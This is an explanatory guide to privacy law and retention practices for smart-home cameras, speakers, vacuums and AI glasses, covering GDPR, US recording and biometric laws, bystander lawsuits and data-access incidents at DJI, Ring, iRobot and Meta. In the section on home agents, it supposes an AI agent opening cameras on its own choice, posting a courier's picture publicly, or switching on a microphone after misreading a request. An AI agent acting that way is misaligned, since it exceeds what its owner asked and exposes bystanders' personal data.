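It is harder to judge whether the exemption covers a doorbell that films only the household's own step. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on video devices treat a fenced garden as exempt if only the owner and family regularly use it and the camera sees no street or neighbouring land. Couriers use a doorstep every day, so masking the pavement helps but may not be enough. Other factors in the guidelines are whether the owner has a personal relationship with the people filmed and how badly the recording could affect them. An owner can therefore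 claim the exemption more easily when filming a dinner guest than when filming a nanny.

A clip from an indoor camera could also lose the exemption if the owner posted it publicly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice refused the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had described her colleagues on a web page that anyone could open.

In December 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about body cameras on ticket inspectors in Stockholm that people must get the essential information when they are filmed, which makes it harder to inform them only afterwards. A short notice can come first, with the details available elsewhere. If the same rule applies to a doorbell that has lost the household exemption, the owner needs a sign.

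### Why the microphone is harder to justify

In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), an Oxfordshire woman named Fairhurst sued her neighbour, Woodard, over several cameras, including a Ring doorbell. Judge Melissa Clarke accepted the doorbell's filming, because it caught Fairhurst only in passing, but not the filming by a camera over the driveway. She also objected to the audio, because the devices could pick up conversations from well beyond the area they filmed and she thought Woodard could deter crime with much less sound recording. She found that he had also harassed Fairhurst, partly by misleading her about the cameras.

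This was a county court judgment, so other courts don't have to follow it. But its reasoning applies directly to Google's new sound descriptions, because an English owner who turns on the microphone to get them may also record the neighbours' conversations.

U.S. federal law generally lets someone record a private conversation if one participant agrees, and that participant can be the person recording. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's agreement. When an owner talks to a courier through the doorbell, the owner's agreement satisfies the federal rule but not the rule in those states.

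The one-party rule may not cover every conversation a homeowner's camera records. Suppose the nanny phones her sister from the kitchen while a camera records sound. The recording may be illegal even in a one-party state, because neither of them has agreed to it and owning the room doesn't make the homeowner a party to the call.

These laws protect people only where they can reasonably expect privacy, so they probably don't cover two people shouting on the pavement. A clear sign about the recording weakens that expectation and helps the owner argue that people agreed to be recorded. The recording laws generally don't cover video without sound, but other laws forbid secret filming in places such as bathrooms.

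A lawsuit against Google raised the problem of recording people who never set up the device. In *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2019), the plaintiffs argued that children without Google accounts had not consented when Google Assistant recorded them by mistake. In May 2020, a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed some of the claims, with permission to amend them, and let others continue (*In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation*, 2020). Google later settled, which left open whether those children had consented.

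In a newer case, a proposed class action accuses Meta of breaking California's wiretapping law by recording conversations through its AI glasses when nobody had said "Hey Meta" (Levine, 2026, *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit*). It seeks $5,000 per violation on behalf of Californians who bought the glasses. The people the buyers were talking to could make much the same complaint.

### When a European company has duties

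The GDPR's household exemption can exempt an owner from all duties under the regulation, but the GDPR still applies to a company that provides the means of recording.

How much the company has to do depends on whether it is a controller or only a processor acting for the owner. Google says it is only a processor for Nest, but a company's policy doesn't settle the question. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a clothing retailer with Facebook's "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. By the same reasoning, an owner could share responsibility with the camera company for filming the courier, while the company alone would be responsible for using the clip to improve its products.

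The European Data Protection Board's 2021 guidelines on voice assistants address guests directly. They distinguish registered users from people who have no account and people who activate the assistant by accident. An accidental activation doesn't count as consent, and a company that discovers such a recording must delete it unless it has another legal basis for keeping it. The Board also wants people without accounts to be able to exercise their rights, preferably by voice.

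The guidelines advise that an assistant should start comparing voices only when a user asks it to, for example by saying a particular word, rather than constantly analysing every voice in the room to find the owner's. A guest's voice would then not be analysed during dinner, but the advice conflicts with the design of agents that listen continuously to work out who is speaking and to whom. The guidelines are not binding law, and the Board wrote them before such agents were common.

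The rule for face recognition is stricter. Under the GDPR, using a faceprint to identify someone normally requires that person's explicit consent, and a legitimate interest in security is not enough. UK law has the same rule, but Ring launched its face recognition feature, Familiar Faces, in the UK in April 2026, according to Hecht Partners' *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in the American case against Ring.

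### Illinois and Texas

The United States has no general federal law on faceprints. Two state laws have had the most effect:

| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Companies and private individuals | Anyone who captures biometrics for a commercial purpose |
| What it requires | Written notice and a signed release | Notice and consent |
| Who can sue | The person whose data it is | Only the state attorney general |
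| Amount | $1,000, or $5,000 if reckless or intentional | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Ring's face recognition | Off | Off |
| Nest's face recognition | Off | Available |

Illinois's law covers voiceprints as well as faces. Since 2024 it has limited each person to one payment from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way, so a courier scanned weekly for a year could claim only once. The law counts individuals as "private entities", so an owner might also need signed releases. The Texas law probably doesn't apply to an owner who only wants to know who is at the door, because that isn't a commercial purpose.

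Companies have made the large payments. According to EFF, Google paid $1.375 billion to settle a Texas lawsuit that alleged, among other things, that Nest cameras captured the faces of people who didn't use Google's products. Facebook paid $650 million in Illinois over face recognition in photographs, and its parent company, Meta, later paid $1.4 billion in Texas. These were settlements, so they show how large the risk is but don't establish that a doorbell's face recognition is illegal.

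A company's liability may also depend on where its software runs. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim over Face ID because users controlled the face data, which stayed on their own devices. That argument might help a company that does all its face matching on a hub in the owner's home, but it wouldn't help Ring, which matches faces in the cloud. Responsibility could then fall on the hub's owner, and a passer-by would find it much harder to sue an owner than a company.

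Protection is less consistent elsewhere. EFF counts at least 16 states with broader privacy laws that often require companies to get consent before using biometric data, but in many of them only state officials can enforce the law. Washington has had a law since 2023 that individuals can enforce themselves.

### Lawsuits by people who never bought the product

Three sets of cases now test whether bystanders can sue the companies directly. The accounts of the companies' conduct in these cases are allegations. As of 4 November 2026, no court had found Amazon or Google liable or approved a class, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026).

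| Case | Who is suing | What they allege | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sigwalt v. Amazon* | A Virginia man who visited homes with Ring cameras | Ring collected his faceprint without consent | Amazon asked the court to dismiss it in September |
| *In re Nest Privacy Litigation* | Residents of Virginia and California | Nest cameras scan every face in view | Google's response was due on 1 December |
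| Meta smart glasses | Buyers, and a proposed class of bystanders | Meta keeps private videos to train AI | Plaintiffs have added the bystander class |

Charles Sigwalt sued on 1 June. He says he visited friends and relatives without knowing that Ring was collecting his facial data, and believes the company still has it. His lawyers bring six claims, three under Virginia's laws on consumer protection, computer crime and the commercial use of a person's picture, and three for intrusion on privacy, negligence and unjust enrichment. They want to represent everyone in the country whose face the feature has processed.

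A judge consolidated three suits into the Nest case on 4 September. One plaintiff alleges that cameras captured her face as she walked through neighbourhoods and visited homes (Levine, *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*, 2026). She also alleges that Google has no way to exclude children. Another plaintiff, Barbara Trevino, relies partly on the right to privacy in California's constitution. Baird Holm's *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026) describes *Morgan v. Google*, which is not part of the consolidated case.

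Customers brought the original case against Meta. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* reported that dozens of them had joined together and added claims for people who never agreed to appear in the videos or in training data. If the allegations are true, a guest's glasses could send Meta pictures of the invented household's living room even with the household's own camera shut. In Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*, lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg say the new class raises the question of whether privacy laws and product disclosures adequately protect nonusers.

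### Amazon's defence

Amazon and Ring mainly argue that the plaintiffs haven't shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that general state laws can't create biometric rights that lawmakers didn't authorise (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*).

The first argument rests on a real gap in the evidence. A passer-by who sees a doorbell can't tell whether face recognition is on. The plaintiffs in one of the Nest suits concede that they can't identify with certainty which devices scanned them, and they blame Google's design for this. Courts do dismiss privacy claims that lack such details. In a separate case about Gemini and users' emails and chats, a California judge found that the plaintiffs hadn't been specific enough about what data Google had accessed, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For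 Now*. The plaintiffs may amend their claims.

Sigwalt could prove he was scanned more easily than a passer-by could, because his friends could look for him in their Familiar Faces libraries. For strangers, Ring might have to find every camera that had detected them, which it says it can't do. If courts require proof of a scan at the outset, people could lose because they were never notified that they had been scanned.

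A judge can let a biometric claim proceed before the evidence is in, as an earlier case against Ring shows. In 2022, the judge refused to dismiss an Illinois claim by non-owners because the judge couldn't yet determine whether Ring had the capacity to identify individuals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ring Loses Bid to Dismiss Biometric Claims Over Doorbell Cameras*. Ring said at the time that none of its products used facial recognition, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Must Face Biometric Privacy Claims Over Ring Doorbells*. Ring now sells facial recognition, though not in Illinois.

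The second argument looks stronger against Sigwalt than against the Californians. Virginia's data protection act leaves enforcement to the attorney general, and its definition of biometric data excludes data generated from a photograph or video, an exclusion that arguably covers doorbell faceprints. Virginia's highest court has also refused to recognise a general claim for intrusion on privacy. California does recognise one, and its constitutional right to privacy applies to companies as well as the government. Trevino therefore has a more direct claim, but she still has to show a serious invasion of privacy on a public street.

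### What a bystander can demand

If the GDPR applies to an owner, a courier can ask what the camera records and why, get a copy of the footage, object to the filming and ask for deletion. The owner normally has a month to answer and can refuse deletion in some cases, for instance if the clip is evidence for a legal claim. The owner doesn't have to start identifying people just to answer requests, so a courier who gives the time of a visit shouldn't need to supply a photograph for a face search.

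These rights are hard to enforce. The UK regulator tells people filmed by a neighbour's camera that it is highly unlikely to take enforcement action against a home user. The people filmed can sue for compensation, as Fairhurst did, but few couriers would sue over a doorbell camera. A complaint about the manufacturer may be more worthwhile, since one decision could change the settings for every customer.

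In most of the United States, a bystander can legally demand little from an owner who records silent video of a doorstep. State privacy laws can give people the right to see or delete their data, but mainly when the data is held by a company above a certain size. Sigwalt's lawyers argue that such rights are of little use to people who don't know anyone has collected their data. In Illinois, a person who refuses to sign a release can sue a company that collects their faceprint anyway.

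### When the agent decides to look or share

These laws assume that a person or a company decided to record. But an owner may ask an agent only whether everything is all right at home, leaving the agent to choose which camera to open. No court seems to have decided who is responsible when an agent makes that choice in a home.

An agent has no legal personality, so it can't be the controller under the GDPR. Where the household exemption doesn't apply, the owner is the obvious candidate, having chosen to install the agent and given it access. But if the company designed the agent to describe every clip by default, or uses the results for itself, it has made some of the decisions too. Joint responsibility, as in *Fashion ID*, would then fit better than treating the company as a processor that only follows the owner's instructions.

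An owner could also lose the exemption because of what an agent does. If the owner asks it to "find out whose parcel this is" and it posts a picture of the courier on a public neighbourhood page, the owner has published personal data in much the same sense as Lindqvist did. The owner could say that nobody told the agent to post it, which might reduce the blame but wouldn't help the courier.

American recording laws generally apply only to intentional recording. An owner whose agent switches on a microphone after misreading a request could argue that the recording was an accident. That argument gets weaker if the accidents continue and the owner leaves the agent's access unchanged. In California, a law in force since January 2026 bars people and companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't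 cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

As in the Otter case, the company's defence depends partly on what it does with the recording. A company that only passes sound to the owner's agent would have a stronger defence than one that also trains models on the recording.

The biometric laws also leave a gap when agents identify people without measuring their faces. Baird Holm notes that Nest's feature can use clothing colour and body size when a face is hidden. An agent could also search written descriptions for "the tall courier with the grey beard". Illinois's law excludes physical descriptions such as height and hair colour. Under the GDPR, a description that singles out one person is personal data, so the regulation still applies.

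### The household's devices in two places

The table compares an EU country with Illinois. Its entries give the likely starting position, since courts have decided few of these points for a private home.

| Device | EU country | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Doorbell camera | The owner has duties if it films the pavement or a neighbour's land; unclear if it films only the step | Silent video is generally lawful; a faceprint needs a signed release |
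| Doorbell microphone | Hard to justify if it picks up conversations beyond the step | Secretly recording a private conversation needs everyone's consent |
| Living-room camera | Probably exempt for family and guests, doubtful for the nanny | Generally lawful without sound; the nanny's private calls are protected |
| Kitchen speaker | The company needs a legal basis for keeping guests' voices | A voiceprint needs a signed release |
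| Robot vacuum's camera | As for the living-room camera; the company has duties for any pictures it receives | Few specific rules unless it measures faces or records speech |
| Wearable fall alarm | The company may need the grandparent's explicit consent to use health data | Mostly depends on the company's terms and general consumer law |
| Lock with entry codes | Probably exempt for family, doubtful if it tracks the nanny's hours | A code isn't biometric; a fingerprint reader may need signed releases |
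| Motion sensors, door sensors and lights | As for the lock | Few specific rules |

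## Deciding what is kept and for how long

These laws seldom set the number of days a household may keep a recording. The owner has to choose a retention period (how long recordings and anything derived from them stay in storage) or accept the company's default. With an agent, the owner has several periods to choose, because a single visit can produce half a dozen records and deleting one may leave the others.

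### What one visit leaves behind

Suppose a courier comes to the door, a model describes the clip, and one of the adults asks a speaker about it. Depending on the features in use, the household could end up with all of these:

| Record | Where it comes from | How to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Video and audio | The doorbell | Delete the camera's history, and separately any clips that somebody saved or shared |
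| Written descriptions | A model that processes the clip | Delete the clip, then any notifications and AI chats that repeat the text |
| Transcripts | Questions to the assistant | Delete them in the assistant's activity history |
| Faceprints and voiceprints | Face or voice recognition | Remove the person's profile |
| Agent memory | Facts the agent saved for later | Delete the saved notes |
| Logs | Locks, lights and sensors | Clear the device history in the hub and in the maker's app |
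| Training copies | Records a company used to improve its models | Opt out beforehand, since a trained model usually stays |

The second row is uncertain because Google's instructions for its camera descriptions give no separate storage period. This suggests that the descriptions are deleted with the clip but doesn't confirm it.

Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, as of May 2026, are more explicit about what Amazon keeps after a deletion. If an owner shares a photo with Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, and later deletes it, Amazon may keep the text it extracted, a description of the photo and any calendar entries it made. Deleting a spoken request removes the recording and the transcript but can leave a record of what Alexa did in response. This is sometimes sensible, because a person who deletes "wake me at six" probably still wants the alarm. But if the request was to remember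 the grandparent's hospital appointment, the remaining record contains the private information.

Deletion also takes time, and Amazon may use the data to personalise answers until the deletion finishes. Amazon may keep copies it no longer links to the account, and systems it has already trained on the data.

Logs are easy to overlook. Amazon lets users have the history of other makers' devices deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months, but it may keep a summary, such as that a certain light is often on in the evening. When people operate a Nest device directly, including a door lock, Google keeps the usage data until the owner deletes the account and doesn't show it in the owner's activity history.

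### The case over children's recordings

In May 2023, the US government sued Amazon over Alexa. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleged that Amazon's default settings kept voice recordings and transcripts indefinitely, even if a family had stopped using the account years earlier. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. Federal rules let a company keep a young child's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for.

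The complaint also alleged that until mid-2019, Amazon kept the transcript after a parent deleted a child's recording, and continued to use the transcript to improve its products. The play button and the text both disappeared from the parent's screen, so it looked as if Amazon had deleted both the recording and the transcript.

Location data from the Alexa app had a similar problem. According to the complaint, Amazon discovered in February 2018 that some of this data remained after deletion requests, and marked the fault as corrected that October. In April 2019 it found that the fault remained, and it was still finding deletion errors in early 2022. If that account is right, a large company can lose track of its copies of customers' data, and customers have no way to check whether their data has been deleted.

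Amazon settled the case, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, the court's order requires the company to pay $25 million, delete child profiles that have been unused for 18 months unless a parent asks to keep them, delete voice and location data on request, and explain its retention practices. The FTC, the consumer-protection agency behind the case, said the order would also bar Amazon from using data covered by deletion requests to create or improve products. Amazon denied breaking the law and said it kept recordings until parents deleted them so that parents could see how their children used Alexa and the company could improve its services.

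### What "Don't save recordings" saves

In March 2025, Amazon withdrew the option to keep voice commands on the speaker, citing AI features that need its cloud. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reported that the option had worked on only three Echo models, for US customers who used them in English, and that fewer than 0.03% of customers had turned it on. The withdrawal therefore affected few people, though they were presumably the customers who cared most about the option.

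The name of the replacement setting, "Don't save recordings", is misleading. Amazon deletes the audio after processing the request, but its *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically* says that transcripts stay until a chat has been inactive for 30 days. A user who wants the text gone sooner has to delete it by hand.

Amazon's 2023 statement listed "Alexa, delete what I just said" among its privacy controls. That command no longer works with Alexa+, according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*. A guest who notices that the speaker recorded something therefore has to ask the account holder to delete it in the app.

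### Google's and Amazon's periods in 2026

| Record | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Camera video | Often 30 or 60 days with a subscription; 3 or 6 hours without | Up to 180 days on Ring |
| Questions to the assistant | 18 months by default | Until the user deletes them, unless the user chooses 3 or 18 months |
| Questions, with saving off | Up to 24 hours | Audio until processed, text for 30 days after the chat's last use |
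| Saved notes | No period given | No period given |
| Alexa voice and face profiles | Does not apply | 18 months after the last match |

Camera subscriptions that add useful features also tend to include longer video storage. Google's $10 monthly plan includes 30 days of event video, according to 9to5Google, and written descriptions and search require the $20 plan.

Some of Google's retention periods fit their purpose. Horne (2026), in *Google Home’s latest update tackles one of voice control’s biggest annoyances*, reported in July that Gemini for Home could follow a conversation for up to 15 minutes, which is about as long as anyone needs to ask a follow-up question. But Google keeps the transcript for 18 months by default and, while the history is on, uses it to train generative AI models, according to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*.

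Google says it doesn't train its models on the speech of guests it can't identify. It also says it stores their transcripts "temporarily", but doesn't specify how many days. Guests have no activity history of their own, so they can't look up what Google stored.

Saved memories are the least settled category. Droid Life (2026) reported that Google's indoor cameras can now store details about a pet, so that an alert names Fido instead of "a dog". Alexa+ saves notes at users' request, and Amazon warns that anyone using the household's devices may be able to access them. If the grandparent asks Alexa+ to save the name of a medicine, a visitor might hear it read back.

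Companies that make wearables can store messages from people other than the owner. On Amazon's smart glasses and earbuds, Alexa can read out notifications from the owner's phone, and Amazon keeps them in its cloud "for a limited time" so that the owner can hear them again. A friend who texts the owner would have no reason to expect Amazon to keep a copy.

### Working out a period

A household can keep each record for as long as the task needs it, plus a margin for foreseeable delays. The government's lawyers used similar reasoning about Alexa when they argued that Amazon needed a child's recording for only a few seconds to answer a request, and that neither parental review nor better speech recognition justified keeping it forever.

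For a parcel alert, the filter might need the doorbell picture for one minute. A generous margin of 14 minutes would allow for an occasional hub restart, so the picture can be deleted after 15 minutes. Investigating a stolen parcel is a separate task with its own retention period. If the adults check their deliveries within two days and allow one more day to save a clip, they need three days of video.

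The period determines how many sightings of passers-by are in storage at any time. With forty a day, spread evenly over day and night, the totals are:

| Period | Stored sightings |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Fewer than 1, on average |
| 6 hours | 10 |
| 3 days | 120 |
| 30 days | 1,200 |
| 180 days | 7,200 |

These figures count sightings rather than people, so a neighbour who walks past every day is counted each time. Repeated sightings make long storage worse in one respect, because 180 days of recordings of the same neighbour show a routine that three days would barely reveal.

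Aiming the camera better also reduces the total. If masking the pavement cuts sightings from 40 a day to 5, 30 days of video holds 150 of them, not far above the 120 that the unmasked camera stores in three days. Masking the pavement and keeping video for only three days reduces the total to 15.

For the invented household, the periods might be:

| Record | Latest need | Margin | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
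| Picture for the parcel alert | 1 minute | 14 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Doorbell clips, in case of theft | 2 days | 1 day | 3 days |
| "Child's code used today" | 6 p.m. | None | Until 6 p.m. |
| Living-room clip after a fall alarm | A doctor's visit within a week | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Questions to the kitchen speaker | The reply | Up to a day, set by Google | 24 hours |

The three-day period also fits the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on video devices, which say that an owner needs stronger justification the longer footage is stored, especially beyond 72 hours. For the child's code, clearing the signal at six doesn't erase the hub's history of when the signal changed, so the owner also has to shorten how long the hub keeps that history.

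Products may not offer the calculated retention period. Google's *Delete video history and snapshots* explains how to erase a camera's whole history or turn it off, but not how to set a three-day limit. The household could erase the history by hand every third day, but somebody will forget. It could also drop the subscription and keep only a few hours of history. A recorder inside the home may let the owner choose the period.

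### Footage that proves useful later

People keep video partly because they can't predict what they will need. A crime may be discovered weeks later, and a nanny may need an old clip to answer a false accusation. Calculating a retention period can't solve this problem, because a margin long enough to cover every possible event would mean keeping everything.

The Nancy Guthrie case shows how much a few seconds of doorbell video can matter. Guthrie, the mother of the television presenter Savannah Guthrie, disappeared from her home in the Tucson area on 1 February 2026. Her Google Nest doorbell was disconnected shortly before two in the morning, and its software detected movement soon afterwards. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the county sheriff, Chris Nanos, said there was no footage because the camera had no paid subscription and the data had been overwritten.

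On 10 February, the FBI released video from the doorbell showing a masked person outside the door. Its director, Kash Patel, said investigators had worked for days to recover the video from "residual data located in backend systems", according to Fortune (2026). In a statement quoted by TechRadar, the FBI also credited private-sector partners. Neither statement explained how the recovery worked.

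Tom's Guide reported that the doorbell saves about three hours of event video even without a subscription. Once that video expires, the owner can no longer see it in the app, but the recovery shows that some of the data can still exist on a company's systems.

The Guthrie case doesn't show that Google ignores deletion requests, because nobody has reported that Guthrie deleted anything. Google tells owners that video they delete "can't be recovered" and that it keeps no backups. The case also doesn't show how long residual data lasts. According to *Nancy Guthrie case* (Moorman, 2026), Patel said in July that investigators may have lost doorbell footage because the FBI was brought in late. Patel was criticising another agency's handling of the case, but if the criticism is right, residual data does disappear on a schedule that neither the owner nor the police control.

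A short retention period limits what the owner, the family and the agent can search, but it can't guarantee that the company keeps no copy. That guarantee requires the data never to reach the company, for example because a filter runs on a hub in the home and sends out only "parcel present".

The Guthrie case supports long storage less than it first appears to. Guthrie's disappearance came to light the same day, so three days of properly stored video would have covered that night. Months of video would help only if something relevant had happened earlier, such as somebody watching the house. Video also doesn't always solve a case. In July a former FBI agent called the investigation "completely cold", according to IBTimes UK's *'The Case Is Completely Cold'* (2026).

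An owner with a specific reason, such as repeated break-ins, can justify a longer period for the doorbell while the problem lasts. Keeping footage for 30 days instead of three would add 1,080 sightings, though leaving written descriptions off would at least make the footage harder to search. Otherwise, the household can keep the short period and save the relevant clips when something happens. Saved clips no longer expire with the rest, so whoever saves them also notes why and sets a date to delete them. This approach will miss an incident that nobody notices for a month.

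### When the nanny leaves

Domestic workers have asked employers to erase their recordings when a job ends, and by then the nanny may appear in every kind of record. The adults could go through them in this order:

1. Ask whether the nanny wants a copy of any clip, for instance as evidence in a dispute, before deleting anything.
2. Delete the saved clips and the history of each camera.
3. Remove the nanny's lock code and any face or voice profile, and clear the lock's history as far as the app allows.
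4. Search the assistant's activity, its saved notes and any connected AI app's chats for the nanny's name, and delete what turns up.

None of this will remove the nanny's words from a model that a company has already trained, so the adults should turn off training, where the company allows it, before the nanny's first day.

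## Keeping company staff, contractors and strangers out of the recordings

The owner's settings limit the agent and other household members, but not the company that makes the device, which can access whatever reaches its servers. The invented household, for example, doesn't let its agent use the robot vacuum's camera. If that vacuum had been a DJI Romo in early 2026, a man in Barcelona could still have used the camera, because DJI's servers didn't check which vacuum belonged to whom.

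Least privilege therefore has to apply inside the company too. Its servers should release a recording only to someone entitled to it, and its employees and contractors should be able to open only what their current task requires. Companies failed to do this in four incidents because a server skipped a check, staff had too much access, or pictures collected to train AI went to outside workers.

### One token, 7,000 vacuums

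Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and copied the token that proved he owned it. When he connected, about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded.

*The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a Verge article reposted by Digitpatrox, describes a demonstration Azdoufal gave to The Verge. In nine minutes, his laptop catalogued 6,700 devices and collected over 100,000 messages, which included the rooms each vacuum was cleaning and the obstacles it had met. With only the serial number of a reviewer's vacuum, he obtained an accurate floor plan of the reviewer's home in another country. He said he had also been able to watch and listen through the vacuums' cameras and microphones, and had tested this with a friend, but DJI had blocked that access before the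 demonstration.

DroneXL (2026) traced the fault to the server that passes messages between the vacuums and their owners' apps. It should have worked like this:

1. Each vacuum sends its messages to the server under a label of its own.
2. An app presents a token, and the server confirms that the token is genuine.
3. The app asks for the messages under a certain label.
4. The server checks that the token's owner also owns that vacuum, and refuses if not.

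DJI's server left out the fourth step, so an app with any genuine token could request every label at once. DJI had always encrypted the traffic, as it pointed out, but this didn't help because the encryption protected messages on their way to the server and Azdoufal was reading them after they arrived. Storing room maps on the device, which DroneXL had earlier praised the Romo for, offers little protection if the vacuum sends them to anyone the server lets in.

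DJI says its own review found the fault in late January, before two researchers reported it, though Azdoufal doubts this. The company patched its servers on 8 and 10 February. About half an hour after DJI told The Verge that it had resolved the issue, Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still sending him data, because the first patch hadn't reached every server. DJI attributed nearly all the unauthorised activity to researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". On 17 February, DroneXL reported that at least one other vulnerability was still open.

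The Romo already held several security certificates, according to DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, but certification evidently hadn't caught a missing check on the server. A later penetration test, in which specialists try to break in, found no critical, high-risk or medium-risk problems in the Romo P2 and its app. That is reassuring about the vacuum and the app, but the February fault was on the server.

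### Ring employees who could open any video

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleged that before September 2017, Ring gave every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine full access to every customer's videos, whether or not their work required it. It also alleged that until July 2017, they could download and share the videos freely.

Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and "Master Bathroom", often for an hour or more a day. A colleague noticed and told her supervisor, who at first said it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor took the report further only after noticing that the man was watching just "pretty girls", and Ring then fired him.

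Ring narrowed its staff's access in stages, and the FTC described further incidents along the way:

| Date | Incident | Ring's next change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | A colleague reports the employee | Support agents need the customer's consent; engineers keep full access |
| January 2018 | An employee finds a colleague's camera through her email address and watches her videos | Engineers need a business reason |
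| February 2018 | A contractor builds an unauthorised route to customers' videos | Ring stops the Ukrainian team from building such routes |
| May 2018 | An employee tells a customer's ex-husband about the customer's recordings | From February 2019, most staff need the customer's consent |

Ring learned of these incidents because people reported them. It had no basic system for detecting misuse before February 2019, so the FTC concluded that Ring could not know how many others had occurred. Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC later sent customers more than $5.6 million in 117,044 payments, or about $48 each.

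Outside attackers also broke into the devices of more than 55,000 US customers from January 2019 to March 2020, by guessing passwords or trying ones stolen from other websites. Ring had offered a second login step since May 2019, but fewer than 2% of customers turned it on that year. Owners could have prevented most such attacks by using a unique password and the second step, but a nanny in front of the camera had to rely on the owner to do so.

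### Test pictures from iRobot's vacuums

iRobot, which makes the Roomba, ran a trial in 2020 in which employees and paid volunteers let test vacuums collect data in their homes. Pictures of one woman on the toilet later ended up on social media, according to Pringle (2023). The leak came to light in 2022 through an investigation by MIT Technology Review.

HotHardware reported that each test vacuum carried a green sticker with the words "video recording in progress". iRobot left it to the testers to remove anything they considered sensitive from the rooms, including children. The company would not release the testers' signed agreements, so it isn't clear whether the testers knew that people would look at the pictures to label them for AI training.

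The main missing safeguard was a limit on what the labellers could see. Labellers marking furniture don't need to see recognisable people, and software could have blurred people before the images were sent. iRobot said it was ending its relationship with the service provider that had leaked the images and taking steps to prevent another leak, but removing one contractor doesn't stop the next one's workers from copying what is on their screens.

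A visitor to a tester's home had even less protection than the tester. The company's only notice in the room was a sticker on a machine moving around at ankle height.

### What reviewers saw through Meta's glasses

In February 2026, workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, told the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten about footage they had labelled from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. The footage showed people having sex, using the toilet, undressing and handling bank details, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. A lawsuit filed in March, since widened to include bystanders, alleges that some workers could see identifiable faces despite Meta's efforts to anonymise the footage.

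Meta disputes the lawsuit's allegations, and no court has ruled on them. But its spokesperson confirmed to Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, that the company may review what people share with Meta AI, and said it filters the material to help remove identifying information. Human review is therefore undisputed, but the evidence about what reviewers saw and how well the filter worked comes mainly from the workers' accounts.

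Fortune (2026) reported in July that photos and videos stay private unless the wearer shares them. However, a wearer can share a picture by asking a question. According to UploadVR, asking "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?" makes the glasses capture what is in front of them. If the glasses wrongly detect "Hey Meta", they can take a picture nobody wanted, and a reviewer may see it. With the Live AI feature, this can include video clips.

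Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation, saying that Sama didn't meet its standards. On 16 April, Sama gave 1,108 employees redundancy notices. British and Kenyan regulators began investigations, and in October US senators asked Meta how it was reducing the privacy risks, according to *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* (Dent, 2026). The workers who had looked at the footage and described the practice lost their jobs, but human review continued, and Meta was still describing it as normal practice in September.

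European law may soon make this kind of reuse easier. Soares (2026) reported on 2 December, in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, that EU member states back GDPR changes that would explicitly recognise a company's legitimate interest as a basis for training AI on personal data. The proposals would also remove people's unconditional right to object. Anyone the glasses recorded would then find it harder to keep the footage out of a model, even if they knew about the recording.

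### Whether better settings would have protected bystanders

| Incident | Cause | What a careful owner could have done | Would bystanders still have been at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | Broken authorisation | Switch the vacuum off or cover its camera | Yes |
| Ring staff | Excessive staff access | Remove the camera | Yes |
| iRobot | Reuse for training | Stay out of the trial, or keep people away from the vacuum | Yes, in testers' homes |
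| Meta glasses | Reuse for training | Leave Meta AI off | Probably not, if it stayed off |

The Romo and Ring incidents are the clearest cases of bystanders being at risk whatever the owner's settings. Even if an owner had given the agent no access, chosen a strong password and told the nanny about every device, a Ring engineer could still have watched her, because no setting in the app controlled the engineer's access.

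Whether a company can reuse recordings for training usually depends on a choice the owner makes, such as joining a trial or turning on an AI feature. An owner can protect visitors by declining, but can also carelessly give away visitors' pictures by accepting. The invented household can leave training options off and run the vacuum while the nanny and guests are out. A laser-guided vacuum with no camera or microphone would avoid the problem altogether.

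### A check on every request

Saltzer and Schroeder described the remedy for the Romo fault in 1975. Alongside least privilege, they set out the principle that a system should check every access to every object. For a vacuum, this means the server has to check that the account is allowed to access that device each time an app requests a picture, a map or a message, even if it approved the same app a second earlier.

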